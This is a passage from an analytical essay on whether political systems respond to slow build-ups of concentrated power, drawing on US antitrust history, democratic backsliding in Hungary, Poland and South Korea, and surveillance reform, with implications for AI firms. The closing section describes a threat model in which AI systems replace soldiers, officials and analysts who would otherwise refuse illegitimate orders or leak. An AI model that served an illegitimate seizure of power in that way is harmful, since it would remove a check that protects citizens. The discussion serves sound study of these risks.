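These responses rarely began with the general public. Galvin and Hacker note that voters are not usually the first to act against drift, partly because someone has to persuade them that an update would have made things better. Most of the response comes from organised groups and well-placed politicians. So a slow build-up of power might meet resistance in courts and state legislatures even if most people never thought about it. A researcher who looked only at opinion polls would miss that resistance.

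State employment laws give workers individual rights, such as a claim for unpaid wages, but they do little to restore bargaining power. Some union contracts send disputes to private arbitration, and workers can then lose the protection of state laws their allies won. Old unions and new groups also compete for money. Galvin and Hacker conclude that employers and their political allies saw little reason to change course.

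Two of the four policies eventually got a major reform, but health care's took 45 years, from the creation of Medicare and Medicaid in 1965 to the Affordable Care Act. These cases can't show how often drift draws a response, because Galvin and Hacker chose only policies in which drift had large effects. They did find weaker versions of the same reactions in a milder case from housing. Kay and Baines, in *Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies*, regard the variation in responses as a persistent, unsolved problem for theories of drift.

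Galvin and Hacker argue that the winners from drift may split or switch sides if workarounds begin to threaten their influence. *Policy drift and its reversal*, a study of prescription drug coverage in the United States, examines when actors who had favoured drift decide to end it. An AI company might come to prefer a single federal law if the alternative were dozens of different state laws and repeated lawsuits.

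Galvin and Hacker offer some support for the claim's third premise, that the means of reversal weaken over time. They write that people may recognise drift only when it is well advanced, and that by then its beneficiaries may be powerful enough to narrow the options considerably. The labour case fits, since each decade of decline left unions with fewer members to fight for a new law.

In two of these histories, federal law also limited what states could do. Courts held that the 1935 labour act prevented states from regulating even activities that it "arguably" covered, and the 1974 benefits law exempted many employers' health plans from state rules. Reformers who lost in Congress therefore had to work around both laws. A federal AI law that overrode state rules would carry the same risk. It might work better than fifty separate laws while Congress kept it up to date. If Congress stopped updating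 it, opponents of concentrated power would be unable to turn to the states, where, on Galvin and Hacker's evidence, they would probably have gone next.

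## Did past action against corporate power wait for a crisis?

From 1870 on, Midwestern farmers won state laws to restrain the railroads, the biggest private companies of the nineteenth century. At first they had no disaster to point to, which counts against the claim's first premise, that political systems react mainly to sudden, visible events. Congress later passed three major laws on corporate power that no single crisis seems to have prompted: the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Celler-Kefauver Act of 1950. Other responses did follow a shock, including the banking and antitrust laws of 1913 and 1914 and a large federal inquiry into monopoly that began in 1938.

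### Farmers against the railroads

Between 1840 and 1890, companies built a national railroad network with land and money from every level of government. Railroads competed with each other and with barges on routes between large cities. Most farming communities had only one railroad and no navigable river, so they often paid more for a short trip to the nearest hub than shippers paid on long routes between cities, and anyone could see the difference by comparing two bills.

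Kanazawa and Noll (1994), in *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation*, studied Illinois, the first state to set up a permanent economic regulator. Illinois changed its constitution to do so because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1819 that a company's charter was a contract, which a state could not alter unless it had reserved the right. In an 1870 referendum, citizens voted separately on nine articles, including provisions on railroads and grain warehouses, so the returns are unusually good evidence of who wanted regulation. Rural communities voted for it overwhelmingly, whether they had one railroad or several. Support was weaker in counties without a railroad, where a substantial minority seem to have feared that regulation would keep railroads away, though Kanazawa and Noll found no sign that it did.

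Farmers were also organised. *The Economics of American Farm Unrest, 1865-1900* describes the Grange, which they formed in the 1860s to deal with grievances against the railroads, and the parties and alliances that followed. Competition between parties helped them too. In Iowa, Democrats saw resentment of monopolies as a way back to power, and the Anti-Monopoly party they formed sped up the state's railroad law of 1874. Iowa is a less clear case of action without a crisis than Illinois, because a financial panic had begun the year before. These victories were fragile. Iowa soon repealed its law, and successive sessions of the Minnesota legislature undid or limited each other's work.

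Congress was considering railroad regulation long before the court ruling that seems to have prompted the Interstate Commerce Act. *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*, a reference entry, counts more than 150 bills over nearly twenty years, and Union College's *Interstate Commerce Act, February 4, 1887* records that a Senate committee reported a bill in January 1886. Nine months later, in the *Wabash* case, the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate the price of any part of a shipment that crossed state lines. By February 1887 Congress had created a federal railroad commission.

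Scholars disagree about how much *Wabash* contributed. It probably affected the timing of regulation more than the outcome, since supporters of regulation could now turn only to Congress, where a bill was ready. The ruling caused no sudden physical or financial harm of the kind Birkland's definition of a focusing event describes. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, Congress was unsure what the law would do but yielded to public sentiment and group pressure. Enforcement lagged, and American Heritage's *Other Sherman's Legacy* (1990) calls the new commission "singularly ineffective" in its early years.

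### The Sherman Act

In the 1880s, rival companies began to combine under a single set of trustees, an arrangement called a trust. Standard Oil, which by then refined about nine-tenths of American oil, formed one in 1882. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, by 1890 large combinations controlled products such as whiskey, sugar and lead, and opposition had spread among farmers and small businesses, including grocers. Both major parties had made vague promises about monopoly in their 1888 platforms. President Benjamin Harrison asked Congress to act on them, and it passed the Sherman Act with one dissenting vote.

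Historians disagree about why Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. Gordon, in *Sherman Antitrust Act 26 Stat. 209 (1890)*, calls the reasons unclear but points to unsuccessful state laws, a long tradition of hostility to monopoly, and an economic depression. Collins disputes the conventional view that popular anger at big business produced the Act, and argues that large firms as such were not its target. *Revenge*, a paper on Senator John Sherman, who was behind the bill, argues that he acted partly out of spite. He blamed a rival, Russell Alger, for costing him the 1888 presidential nomination, and in the debate he kept mentioning Alger's tenuous connection with the Diamond Match Company. That may be true, but the tactic could work only if a link to a trust could already damage a politician.

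The Act came early and achieved little at first. *Do We Want a New, Tough Antimerger Law?* (Mueller, 1979) places the Act in the middle of what was probably the greatest merger wave in American history. *Amending an Act Entitled "An Act to Supplement Existing Laws"* (House Judiciary Committee, 1949) dates the wave later, from the very end of the nineteenth century to 1907. The later dating better fits the main example, U.S. Steel, which combined more than 170 formerly independent firms in 1901. It also means that Congress acted before the wave began. The Supreme Court contributed to the wave in 1895 by ruling that the Act did not cover a company that refined nearly all of the country's sugar.

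### How Ida Tarbell told a thirty-year story

By 1902 Standard Oil had dominated refining for about two decades, and many adults could hardly remember the industry without it. Its power had grown through hundreds of private deals, most of them too small to be news. That November the journalist Ida Tarbell began a series on the company that ran in *McClure's Magazine*, with breaks, for almost two years.

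Ida Tarbell traced Standard Oil's rise to a secret scheme in 1872. John D. Rockefeller and a few other refiners arranged for railroads to pay them rebates on their own oil and a further sum on every barrel their competitors shipped. The scheme collapsed when oil producers found out and revolted, but by then Rockefeller had bought out most of his competitors in Cleveland. This starting point let Tarbell present the following decades as repeated uses of the same method, with Rockefeller responsible and victims she could name. She worked from court records, testimony to legislatures and interviews, including many with a senior Standard Oil executive.

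A monthly series also gave newspapers something new to discuss every few weeks. Tarbell described the independent refiners of the early 1870s in detail, which gave readers a baseline older than their own memories, much like the fixed starting year in the invented example.

Congress created a Bureau of Corporations in 1903. The bureau reported on Standard's secret railroad rates in 1906, and the Justice Department sued the company later that year. The Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. It is uncertain how much of this was due to Tarbell, because President Theodore Roosevelt's government had sued a large railroad combination before her first instalment appeared, and several states were already pursuing Standard. Her method also depended on a schemer at the centre, so it would be harder to write such a series about the competitive process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which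 has none.

### The Panic of 1907 and the "money trust"

In October 1907 depositors rushed to withdraw their money from New York's trust companies, which did much of what banks do. The country had no central bank, so the financier J. P. Morgan organised a rescue in which he and other bankers lent their own funds. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis uses the episode in a school lesson, *Panic of 1907* (2015), to ask what happens when a small group of men can control a country's finances. The panic did harm, and it also revealed who held power. At first it increased that power, because President Roosevelt agreed not to oppose U.S. Steel's purchase of a competitor after bankers said the deal was necessary to stop the panic spreading.

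The main laws came more than six years after the Panic of 1907. Congress passed an emergency currency act in 1908, and in 1910 a senator and several leading bankers met in private to draft a plan for a central bank. Hearings on the "money trust" began only in 1912. Representative Arsène Pujo led them, and Morgan testified. *Pujo Committee* quotes the majority report as finding a "vast and growing concentration of control of money and credit". Woodrow Wilson won the presidency in November 1912, and Democrats won majorities in both houses. Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act in 1913, then the Clayton Act and the law creating the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914.

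The National Archives credits the Pujo inquiry with all three laws. That probably overstates its role in the antitrust laws, which also came out of a dispute over a 1911 ruling that the Sherman Act banned only unreasonable restraints of trade. The panic influenced banking reform more directly, and bankers helped shape those plans. In both cases an inquiry and an election came between the panic and the law, so the panic played a large role in setting the agenda but a smaller one in deciding what Congress did.

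### A recession, an inquiry and a count of mergers

The American economy fell back into a severe recession in 1937, and some of Franklin Roosevelt's advisers blamed large companies for keeping prices high. In April 1938 he asked Congress for a study of concentrated economic power, and in June Congress created the Temporary National Economic Committee. It held hearings and published dozens of studies until 1941, as the government's attention shifted to the war. The recession led to an inquiry, but no major antitrust law followed at the time, and any new rule it led to came much later.

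In 1949, the House Judiciary Committee was still quoting the inquiry's finding that, for a product picked at random, there was an even chance that four companies made at least 75 per cent of it. The inquiry's chairman, Senator Joseph O'Mahoney, was by then sponsoring what became the Celler-Kefauver Act.

That law closed a gap in the Clayton Act, which barred a company from buying a competitor's shares if the purchase would substantially lessen competition, but did not cover buying its factories and other assets. Few mergers took that form when the act passed in 1914. In 1926 and 1934 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not undo a merger if the buyer had used its shares to acquire the assets quickly enough. Companies adjusted, and the rule became a case of drift. O'Mahoney and Representative Estes Kefauver introduced bills to fix it from 1945 to 1948. The House Judiciary Committee approved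 them twice, but both times they stalled in the Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the floor.

Supporters of the bill cited FTC figures showing that about 2,500 manufacturing and mining companies had disappeared through mergers between 1940 and 1947. Those companies held $5.2 billion in assets, or 5.5 per cent of all manufacturing assets. Buyers with over $5 million in assets acquired more than 70 per cent of the companies, and 93 per cent of the companies acquired had less than $1 million. Several small-business associations testified for the bill, and none testified against it.

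The same figures come to about 0.7 per cent of manufacturing assets a year, which would have alarmed few people. The FTC made a slow change look large, perhaps too large, by adding up eight years from a fixed start. EBSCO's *Celler-Kefauver Act Amends Antitrust Legislation* calls the merger movement weak and says that the FTC was trying to justify its own existence. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Turning Back the Clock* also criticises the FTC's study, but reports that Lina Khan, as head of the agency, called the study a "major driver" of the law. So both critics and admirers treat the statistics as important. There was no crash, but there was a smaller event in 1948, when the Supreme Court allowed U.S. Steel to buy a large western steel fabricator.

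### The build-up that met no response

All of these cases ended in a law, a lawsuit or an inquiry, so they are a biased sample. They can show how often a crisis came before a response, but the premise is about how often a build-up of corporate power gets a response without a crisis.

Laws against corporate power can be much more likely after a crisis even if half of them pass without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that corporate power builds up in 100 industries, and that laws follow in 10 of the 20 that have a crisis and 10 of the 80 that don't. An industry with a crisis then has a 50 per cent chance of a law, compared with 12.5 per cent for one without. A historian who studied only the laws might conclude that crises matter little, because 10 of the 20 laws came without one.

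Hindsight can also make crises seem more important than they were. The United States had so many panics and recessions that one can find a downturn shortly before almost any law, including the Sherman Act.

The best-documented possible case of political non-response is the decline of American antitrust enforcement since the 1970s. *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement* (Lancieri, Posner and Zingales, 2022) traces this decline through case counts, polls, speeches, budgets and court votes. The Justice Department brought an average of 21 antitrust cases a year against Fortune 500 companies from 1955 to 1979, and 6 a year from 1980 to 1997. Cases over monopolisation and similar conduct fell from at least 221 in the earlier period to 22 in the later one, while price-fixing prosecutions, mostly of smaller firms, increased.

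Lancieri and colleagues then asked whether voters had wanted this. No pollster had put the same question about antitrust to the public throughout the period, so they relied on related ones:

| Statement | Agreed in 1959 | Agreed in 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| One or two companies have too much control in many of the largest industries | 57% | 79% |
| A few large companies hold too much power for the good of the nation | 53% | 76% |
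| Many of the largest companies should be broken up | 38% | 53% |

Antitrust enforcement weakened through appointed officials, judges and budgets. No winning presidential platform from 1932 on called for weaker enforcement, and Congress passed no major law weakening it. The Reagan administration loosened the merger guidelines in 1982, and the Supreme Court made cases harder to bring and to win. David Souter told senators in 1990 that antitrust law should guard against concentrated economic power, then voted against enforcement in 20 of 23 cases.

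Antitrust enforcement drew little public attention. Confirmation hearings for the officials who enforce antitrust law averaged 84 minutes under Nixon and 26 under Obama, who took office during the 2008 financial crisis. In a random sample of 20 such nominations, the *New York Times* covered half and gave only one hearing a separate article. Presidents stopped mentioning antitrust in their major speeches after 1980. Public opinion had hardly moved towards big business, but antitrust had lost *salience*, which is how much an issue matters to people, as distinct from which policy they prefer.

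The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 protects small shops from suppliers who give large chains better prices. Small businesses were able to keep the law in place, but they couldn't get it enforced. Official bodies recommended repealing or overhauling it at least four times, and Congress kept it. The FTC issued 758 orders under it between 1960 and 1972, but almost none later.

### Was it business influence or better economics?

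Lancieri and colleagues think big business drove the decline, though they admit to having "no smoking gun". Foreign competition and lower profits gave companies a motive in the 1970s, and they spent heavily on campaigns, lobbying, court briefs and economics courses for judges. Lancieri and colleagues accept that the Chicago School, a group of scholars who wanted antitrust to focus on economic efficiency, had made good criticisms of the law of the 1960s. But economists had challenged Chicago's own theories by the 1980s, and the law did not swing back. Lancieri and colleagues argue that it should have if judges had simply been following the best economics.

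Jonathan Baker replies that newer economics did influence the law, for example in the government's case against Microsoft, and that it often did so against the interests of big companies. He sees no direct evidence that lobbying changed antitrust decisions, and thinks antitrust agencies are harder to capture than regulators of a single industry. He argues that a centre-right coalition replaced a centre-left one and pursued the same goal of widely shared growth by other means. Eleanor Fox accepts much of the argument about corporate influence, but thinks the law had become too broad and doubts that nominees deceived the Senate.

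Herbert Hovenkamp questions what the polls mean. People tell pollsters they dislike big business, then shop at chain stores for the lower prices, and they usually rank prices among their main economic worries. In his view, small firms and trade associations have influenced antitrust more visibly than big companies have, often to keep prices up. Erik Hovenkamp's *Economics or Populism?* (2026) defends economics-based antitrust against a movement that wants the law to give more weight to the political influence of large firms.

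Herbert Hovenkamp accepts that enforcement declined, and there is strong evidence that voters did not ask for this. The evidence that business caused the decline is much weaker. It is also uncertain whether corporate power grew as a result. Lancieri and colleagues cite rising profit margins, but Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, find that the data do not show a widespread decline in competition. If they are right, the public had less to respond to. Still, officials and judges removed much of a check on corporate power over several decades without a vote on it, and there was no broad political reaction until the late 2010s. In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to strengthen enforcement.

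### What separates the cases

The times in this table are approximate. The last column gives the time from the crisis, or from the first serious push if there was no crisis.

| Case | Build-up beforehand | What set off the response | What was done | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois railroad regulation | 20 years | farmers' votes, short-haul prices | power to regulate, 1870 | 5 years |
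| Interstate Commerce Act | 40 years | farmers' pressure, perhaps a court ruling | federal commission, 1887 | nearly 20 years |
| Sherman Act | 10 years | farmers, small firms, party pledges | ban on trusts, 1890 | 2 years |
| Standard Oil | 30 years | Tarbell's series, a willing president | break-up, 1911 | 9 years |
| Laws of 1913 and 1914 | 10 years | Panic of 1907, Pujo inquiry, election | central bank, new antitrust laws | 6 to 7 years |
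| Temporary National Economic Committee | 30 years | recession of 1937–38 | inquiry, no immediate law | 1 year |
| Celler-Kefauver Act | 24 years | merger count, small firms | loophole closed, 1950 | 5 years |
| Weaker enforcement since the 1970s | 40 years or more, disputed | no clear trigger | little before the late 2010s | over 40 years |

A crisis was neither necessary nor sufficient for a law. The recession of 1937 led only to an inquiry, and the crash of 2008 did not revive antitrust. Crises may have made officials take up the issue sooner, but the laws of 1913 and 1914 took longer to arrive than some laws passed without a crisis.

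Whether the people losing out were organised is a better guide to which cases ended in action. Organised farmers, grocers, oil producers or small manufacturers were active in almost every case that did. After the 1970s such groups still existed, as Baker points out, but they had lost political power. Such groups were also better at winning and keeping laws than at getting them enforced, because enforcement happens in offices and courtrooms, where a large membership counts for less.

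Electoral competition seems to have mattered nearly as much. Both parties courted opponents of monopoly in 1888, and in 1912 the main candidates argued about trusts throughout the campaign. For decades after 1980, neither party said much about monopoly, so voters who disliked big business could not easily express that by switching parties.

High prices mattered less than prices that could be used to prove unfair treatment. Kerosene became much cheaper while Standard Oil grew, and the complaint that hurt the company was that it paid less than its competitors for rail transport. Falling prices may also explain why shoppers put up with large retailers.

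This ranking is a judgement and could be wrong, because it rests on a few cases from one country. The cases are also not independent, since the Celler-Kefauver Act amended the Clayton Act, which had supplemented the Sherman Act. They still suggest that the first premise is too strong, because slow build-ups of corporate power have drawn political responses without a crisis, though often decades after the build-up began.

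### Do AI firms have organised losers?

A company that has built its product on a single AI model depends on its supplier much as a farmer with only one railroad did. It would suffer if the supplier raised the price or began selling a competing product. Unlike the farmer, it can switch as long as several firms sell similar models. Its grievance would become serious only once switching was difficult, and by then the supplier would be in a stronger position.

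AI customers have little reason to complain about prices, because the cost of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. The nearest equivalent of the farmers' short-haul railroad bills would be proof that an AI supplier charges dependent customers more than those with alternatives. But large customers often negotiate their terms in private, so they can't easily compare bills as farmers could.

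Competitors made many of the complaints against Standard Oil, but the founders of an AI start-up can often profit from a licence-and-hire deal, so they have little reason to campaign against the buyer. A merger count like the FTC's in 1948 would also miss many of these deals, because the start-up still legally exists.

Electoral pressure is also harder to build. Farmers were a majority in many districts, and nearly every town had a grocer. AI firms' customers are spread across industries and places, and most individual users pay little or nothing. In the case of the benefits agency, the claimants have the strongest complaint, but the agency is the customer and may be quite satisfied with the system. The claimants have no contract with the supplier, see no price and may not know that the supplier exists.

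## How have societies responded when governments gathered power step by step?

Citizens can vote out a government, a remedy that benefit claimants lack against an AI supplier. But an elected government can use its majority to weaken the courts, media and election rules that make voting it out possible. Political scientists have studied this process in dozens of countries, so it offers a broader test of how societies respond to slow change than the few American cases of corporate power.

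### One legal step at a time

Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, distinguishes coups from slower ways of dismantling a democracy. In an *executive coup*, an elected leader suspends the constitution and takes power all at once. In *executive aggrandisement*, the leader weakens the checks on the office one by one, and each change either passes some kind of vote or takes effect by legal decree. Aggrandisement became the more common method. Bermeo counted five executive coups in the 1990s but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

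In Turkey, a 2010 referendum let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the body that disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. Defenders could say that voters had approved these changes or had elected the people who did. Established democracies also change their rules on courts and elections, and the institutions under attack often have poor records.

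Defending such steps as good for democracy seems to reduce public concern. Clayton (2022), in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, ran survey experiments in the United States with real proposals for changing election rules. People saw steps that would enable a later power grab as much less threatening than the power grab itself. They worried even less when politicians from their own party presented the step as good for democracy.

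Bermeo writes that gradual declines in democracy often lack the "bright spark" that sets off resistance. But she notes that aggrandisement happens where the leader is already popular and the opposition weak, so a muted response may owe as much to the leader's popularity as to the pace of change. In a model by Luo and Przeworski, which Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024) review in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, voters can see a popular leader tilting elections and still support him because the likely alternative is worse.

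### Six hours of martial law

At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and accused the opposition of anti-state activities. International IDEA's *Republic of Korea* (2024) reports that analysts saw the decree as a response to parliament's failure to pass his budgets. According to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, more than 1,700 troops went to the National Assembly and offices of the election commission. Even so, 190 of the Assembly's 300 members got into the building, and shortly after 1 a.m. they voted unanimously to end martial law. The cabinet complied at 4.30 a.m. Parliament impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025.

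The soldiers' reluctance helped defeat the martial law attempt in South Korea. Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) reports that one general refused an order to drag lawmakers out of the parliament building because it was "clearly an illegal act". A lawmaker thought other troops were moving slowly on purpose, perhaps because participants in earlier coups had been prosecuted.

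Sudden power grabs can also succeed. According to I-CONnect, a South Korean president ignored the Assembly's vote to lift martial law in 1952. Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's congress in 1992 with broad public support and governed until 2000. Crowds cheered when Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament in 2021, and he won another term in 2024. Yoon, by contrast, was unpopular and faced a hostile parliament, and many South Koreans remembered military rule.

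South Korea also had a slower case of democratic erosion, which *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025) dates to 2008–2016. A response came only after eight years, when journalists revealed that a private confidante of President Park Geun-hye had been editing her speeches. Huge weekly protests followed, parliament impeached Park, and the court removed her in March 2017.

### Hungary and Poland

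In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties' votes. It did so in 2011, and it also changed the election rules, filled the Constitutional Court with its own choices, and gained control of most traditional media. Law and Justice, which governed Poland from 2015 to 2023, never had enough seats to change the constitution, so it used ordinary laws and appointments, starting with the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that reviews legislation.

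Both governments faced large protests:

| Country and date | What people protested against | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, January 2012 | new constitution | it stayed in force |
| Hungary, October 2014 | planned tax on internet use | the government dropped it |
| Hungary, April 2017 | law aimed at the Central European University | the law stayed and the university moved to Vienna |
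| Hungary, February 2024 | pardon in a child abuse case | the president had already resigned, and in April the government proposed new child protection laws |
| Hungary, spring 2025 | law against the Pride march | the law stayed, but a huge march went ahead |
| Poland, December 2015 | takeover of the Constitutional Tribunal | the takeover continued |
| Poland, October 2016 | bill banning nearly all abortions | parliament rejected it |
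| Poland, July 2017 | bills giving politicians more control of the courts | the president vetoed two of three, but similar laws passed in December |
| Poland, October 2020 | Tribunal ruling against most legal abortions | the ruling took effect three months later |

Each wave of protest began over a particular government act, but protesters often went on to complain about much more. The World (2016) describes how Hungarian demonstrations against the internet tax turned into demands to end corruption and reverse Orbán's centralisation of power. Older grievances had evidently persisted, which fits the model in which ignored pressure carries over.

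The table also suggests that governments gave way more readily on a tax or a bill than on control of a court. Bermeo expected changes to electoral rules to seem too arcane for mass protest, and thought leaders could dismiss judges' objections as those of a special interest. Tens of thousands of people did march over the courts in Poland, which partly contradicts this. But many more marched in 2020, when the Tribunal the government had taken over five years earlier restricted abortion. Many people who had put up with the takeover apparently objected to how the court used its power.

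### How the two governments lost

Poland's Law and Justice party won again in 2019. In October 2023 it remained the largest party, with 35 per cent of the vote, but three opposition groups won 248 of the 460 seats. Turnout was 74 per cent. The new government had to work with a president allied with Law and Justice, who could veto its laws.

Fidesz lasted twice as long, keeping its two-thirds majority at the elections of 2014, 2018 and 2022. In 2014 it did so with only about 45 per cent of the vote. Scheppele explains in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (2026) that some rural districts had as few as 30,000 voters and some urban ones up to 90,000, which gave extra weight to the places where Fidesz was strongest.

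The turning point was a scandal that began on 2 February 2024, when the news site 444.hu revealed that Hungary's president, Katalin Novák, had pardoned a man who had helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. She resigned eight days later. Liberties' *Outrage over Clemency Scandal and Corruption Allegation Spark Massive Protests in Hungary* puts the crowd at a protest on 16 February at between 100,000 and 150,000. Péter Magyar, a Fidesz member since 2002 and the ex-husband of the justice minister who had approved the pardon, broke with the party. In March he published a recording in which his ex-wife apparently said that officials had got prosecutors to tamper with evidence in a corruption case.

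Magyar took over a dormant party, Tisza, and spent two years campaigning in villages that earlier opposition leaders had rarely visited. On 12 April 2026, on a turnout of 79 per cent, Tisza won 53 per cent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, because the electoral rules that had enlarged Orbán's majorities also enlarged Tisza's.

Madlovics and Bálint Magyar (2026) argue in *The Defeat of Viktor Orbán's Mafia State* that Orbán's government missed its chance to stop Péter Magyar. At first it ignored him because it had beaten so many challengers before. When it tried to build a criminal case against him, his seat in the European Parliament gave him immunity. It had also never closed down independent online media. In the second part of their analysis, they add that Orbán lacked the capacity to use violence against people who had already mobilised.

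The pardon alone can't explain the result. Inflation had been high, the economy had stagnated, and the EU was withholding billions of euros. Végh (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, argues that oppositions can win if they are ready when a government's legitimacy declines, an argument that resembles Kingdon's account of policy windows. Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, emphasises that people in small places had hidden their views, and that Tisza's campaign showed them how many neighbours agreed. On that account, considerable opposition had built up quietly before the scandal gave it a leader.

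### Did people resist the accumulation or the acts?

These histories suggest that particular acts bring people into the streets, while accumulated grievances affect how many come and what they demand. *Visibility of autocratization and election outcomes* (Hern, 2025) tests this idea more widely, across 98 competitive elections in 25 African countries between 1991 and 2023. Voters removed leaders who were dismantling democracy, but only when the leaders did so publicly and in ways that were hard to defend as democratic, such as arresting opponents on dubious grounds. Obscure changes to voting rules or the courts had no such effect.

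The causation could partly run the other way, since a leader who expects to lose may be the most likely to arrest opponents. Hern examined this possibility in nine recent elections. The study also left out elections that the opposition had no chance of winning, so it provides little evidence about countries where power was already entrenched.

Kaufman describes a trade-off in waiting for a visible act: the threat becomes clearer, but there are fewer ways left to stop it. Of the 24 eroding democracies on his list, 12 became electoral autocracies, where elections continue but are heavily tilted.

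Hungary was one of the 12, but its voters still removed the government. This is evidence against a strong version of the claim's third premise, that the means of reversing concentrated power weaken as it grows. They did weaken in Hungary, but enough survived 16 years for an election to work. Bermeo argued in 2016 that power "can be clawed back" as long as some electoral competition remains, and gave two hopeful examples, Ecuador and Venezuela. Ecuador's president did step down in 2017, but Venezuela's government took away the powers of the parliament that the opposition had just won.

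Winning an election is only part of reversing concentrated power. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) warns that Orbán's four terms left the courts and the media compromised, and that people who can block change remain in place. Without a two-thirds majority, Magyar would have had far fewer ways to remove them.

### Surveillance that nobody could see

Secret surveillance is harder for a society to respond to than a public change like Hungary's new constitution, because people can't object to a build-up they don't know about.

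In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on American opponents of the Vietnam War and kept files on at least 10,000 citizens. The following month the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church. The Church Committee found that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had received copies of international telegrams from American companies for about 30 years. It also found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters and that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation.

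In 1978, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required agencies to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The court meets in secret and at first heard only the government's side. The act didn't cover most surveillance carried out abroad, and Congress never passed a statute defining the FBI's powers. The attorney general issued guidelines instead, which later attorneys general loosened.

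In 1970 a former army officer revealed that the army was spying on civilian protesters, and in 1971 activists stole and published FBI files. The Senate held hearings, but disclosure alone did not lead to a major surveillance law. By 1975 Watergate had forced President Nixon to resign, and voters had elected a Congress eager to restrain the executive.

The same thing happened after 2001. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was wiretapping Americans' international calls without court orders, and in May 2006 *USA Today* reported that it was collecting the phone records of tens of millions of people. Congress responded mostly by making the agency's new power legal. Its 2008 law authorised much of the wiretapping and protected phone companies from lawsuits.

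In June 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden gave journalists thousands of NSA documents. One was a court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. This time the public could read the order itself, and the government had to confirm the programme. A proposal to stop it failed in the House that July by only 12 votes. Two years later, a federal appeals court found the collection illegal just before the law behind it was due to expire, so Congress had to act. The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to get a court's approval to request specific ones.

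The Freedom Act ended the surveillance programme that was easiest to explain to voters but kept one that many specialists considered more useful. Under that programme, created in 2008, the government can collect foreigners' messages from American internet companies, including their exchanges with Americans. Congress renewed this power in 2018 and 2024.

### Crises that enlarge power

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs gave opponents of concentrated power a reason not to hope for a crisis, even if slow accumulation escapes notice. He argued that American government grows like a ratchet. In a war or depression, people demand action and officials take new powers. Afterwards the government gives up only some of them. New agencies have staff and clients who defend them, courts have approved new uses of authority, and the public has become used to a larger state. In 1943,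 for example, Congress made employers deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and employers still deduct it today.

When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001, it set 16 of the act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005 as a precaution, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The government later used one of the other two as its legal basis for collecting phone records in bulk. More recently, Orbán's government in Hungary ruled by decree under a state of emergency that it justified first by COVID-19 and then by the war in Ukraine.

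The ratchet thesis fits other evidence less well. Federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of American output in 1940 to over 40 per cent in 1944, but fell back to about 11 per cent by 1948. Governments also grow in peacetime. Sweden, for example, stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest states in Europe. Higgs could reply that he cared more about authority than spending, but authority is much harder to measure, so this version of the thesis is difficult to test.

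Governments often seem to keep the powers they gain, but there are plenty of exceptions. In 1976 Congress ended the special powers that presidents still held under four old emergencies, one dating from 1933. The phone-records power in the PATRIOT Act lapsed in 2020, when Congress failed to renew it.

Whether a crisis expands or limits government power depends largely on whom it discredits. Attacks and epidemics tend to make people look to the government for protection. Watergate and the Church Committee exposed abuses by the government, and the laws that followed limited its power. An AI-enabled cyberattack by a hostile state might therefore give officials and their AI suppliers more power, while proof that a government agency had used AI against its critics might lead to new limits.

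### If AI replaced the people who refuse and leak

Nearly all of these responses depended on insiders. Snowden worked for an NSA contractor, and Péter Magyar had belonged to Fidesz for two decades. Ésik recounts that shortly before the Hungarian election, a police captain named Bence Szabó spent 90 minutes on camera describing how the intelligence service had tried to recruit informers in Tisza. In South Korea, insiders' reluctance gave parliament time to vote, though insiders did not start the response. *The Martial Law Crisis*, published by The Diplomat in 2025, credits lower-ranking soldiers in particular.

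Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this check could disappear if AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues share this concern. Anthropic makes a similar point in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to refuse, as a soldier or official might, to help with an illegitimate seizure of power.

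Leaks would become rarer as well. In the earlier surveillance example, software reduced the number of analysts from about 400 to 5. Suppose each analyst has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. With 400 analysts, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 98 per cent. With 5, it is about 5 per cent, and the average wait for the first leak is around 20 years. The real rate is probably much lower, given that the telegram programme stayed secret for three decades, but halving the staff would still roughly double the wait.

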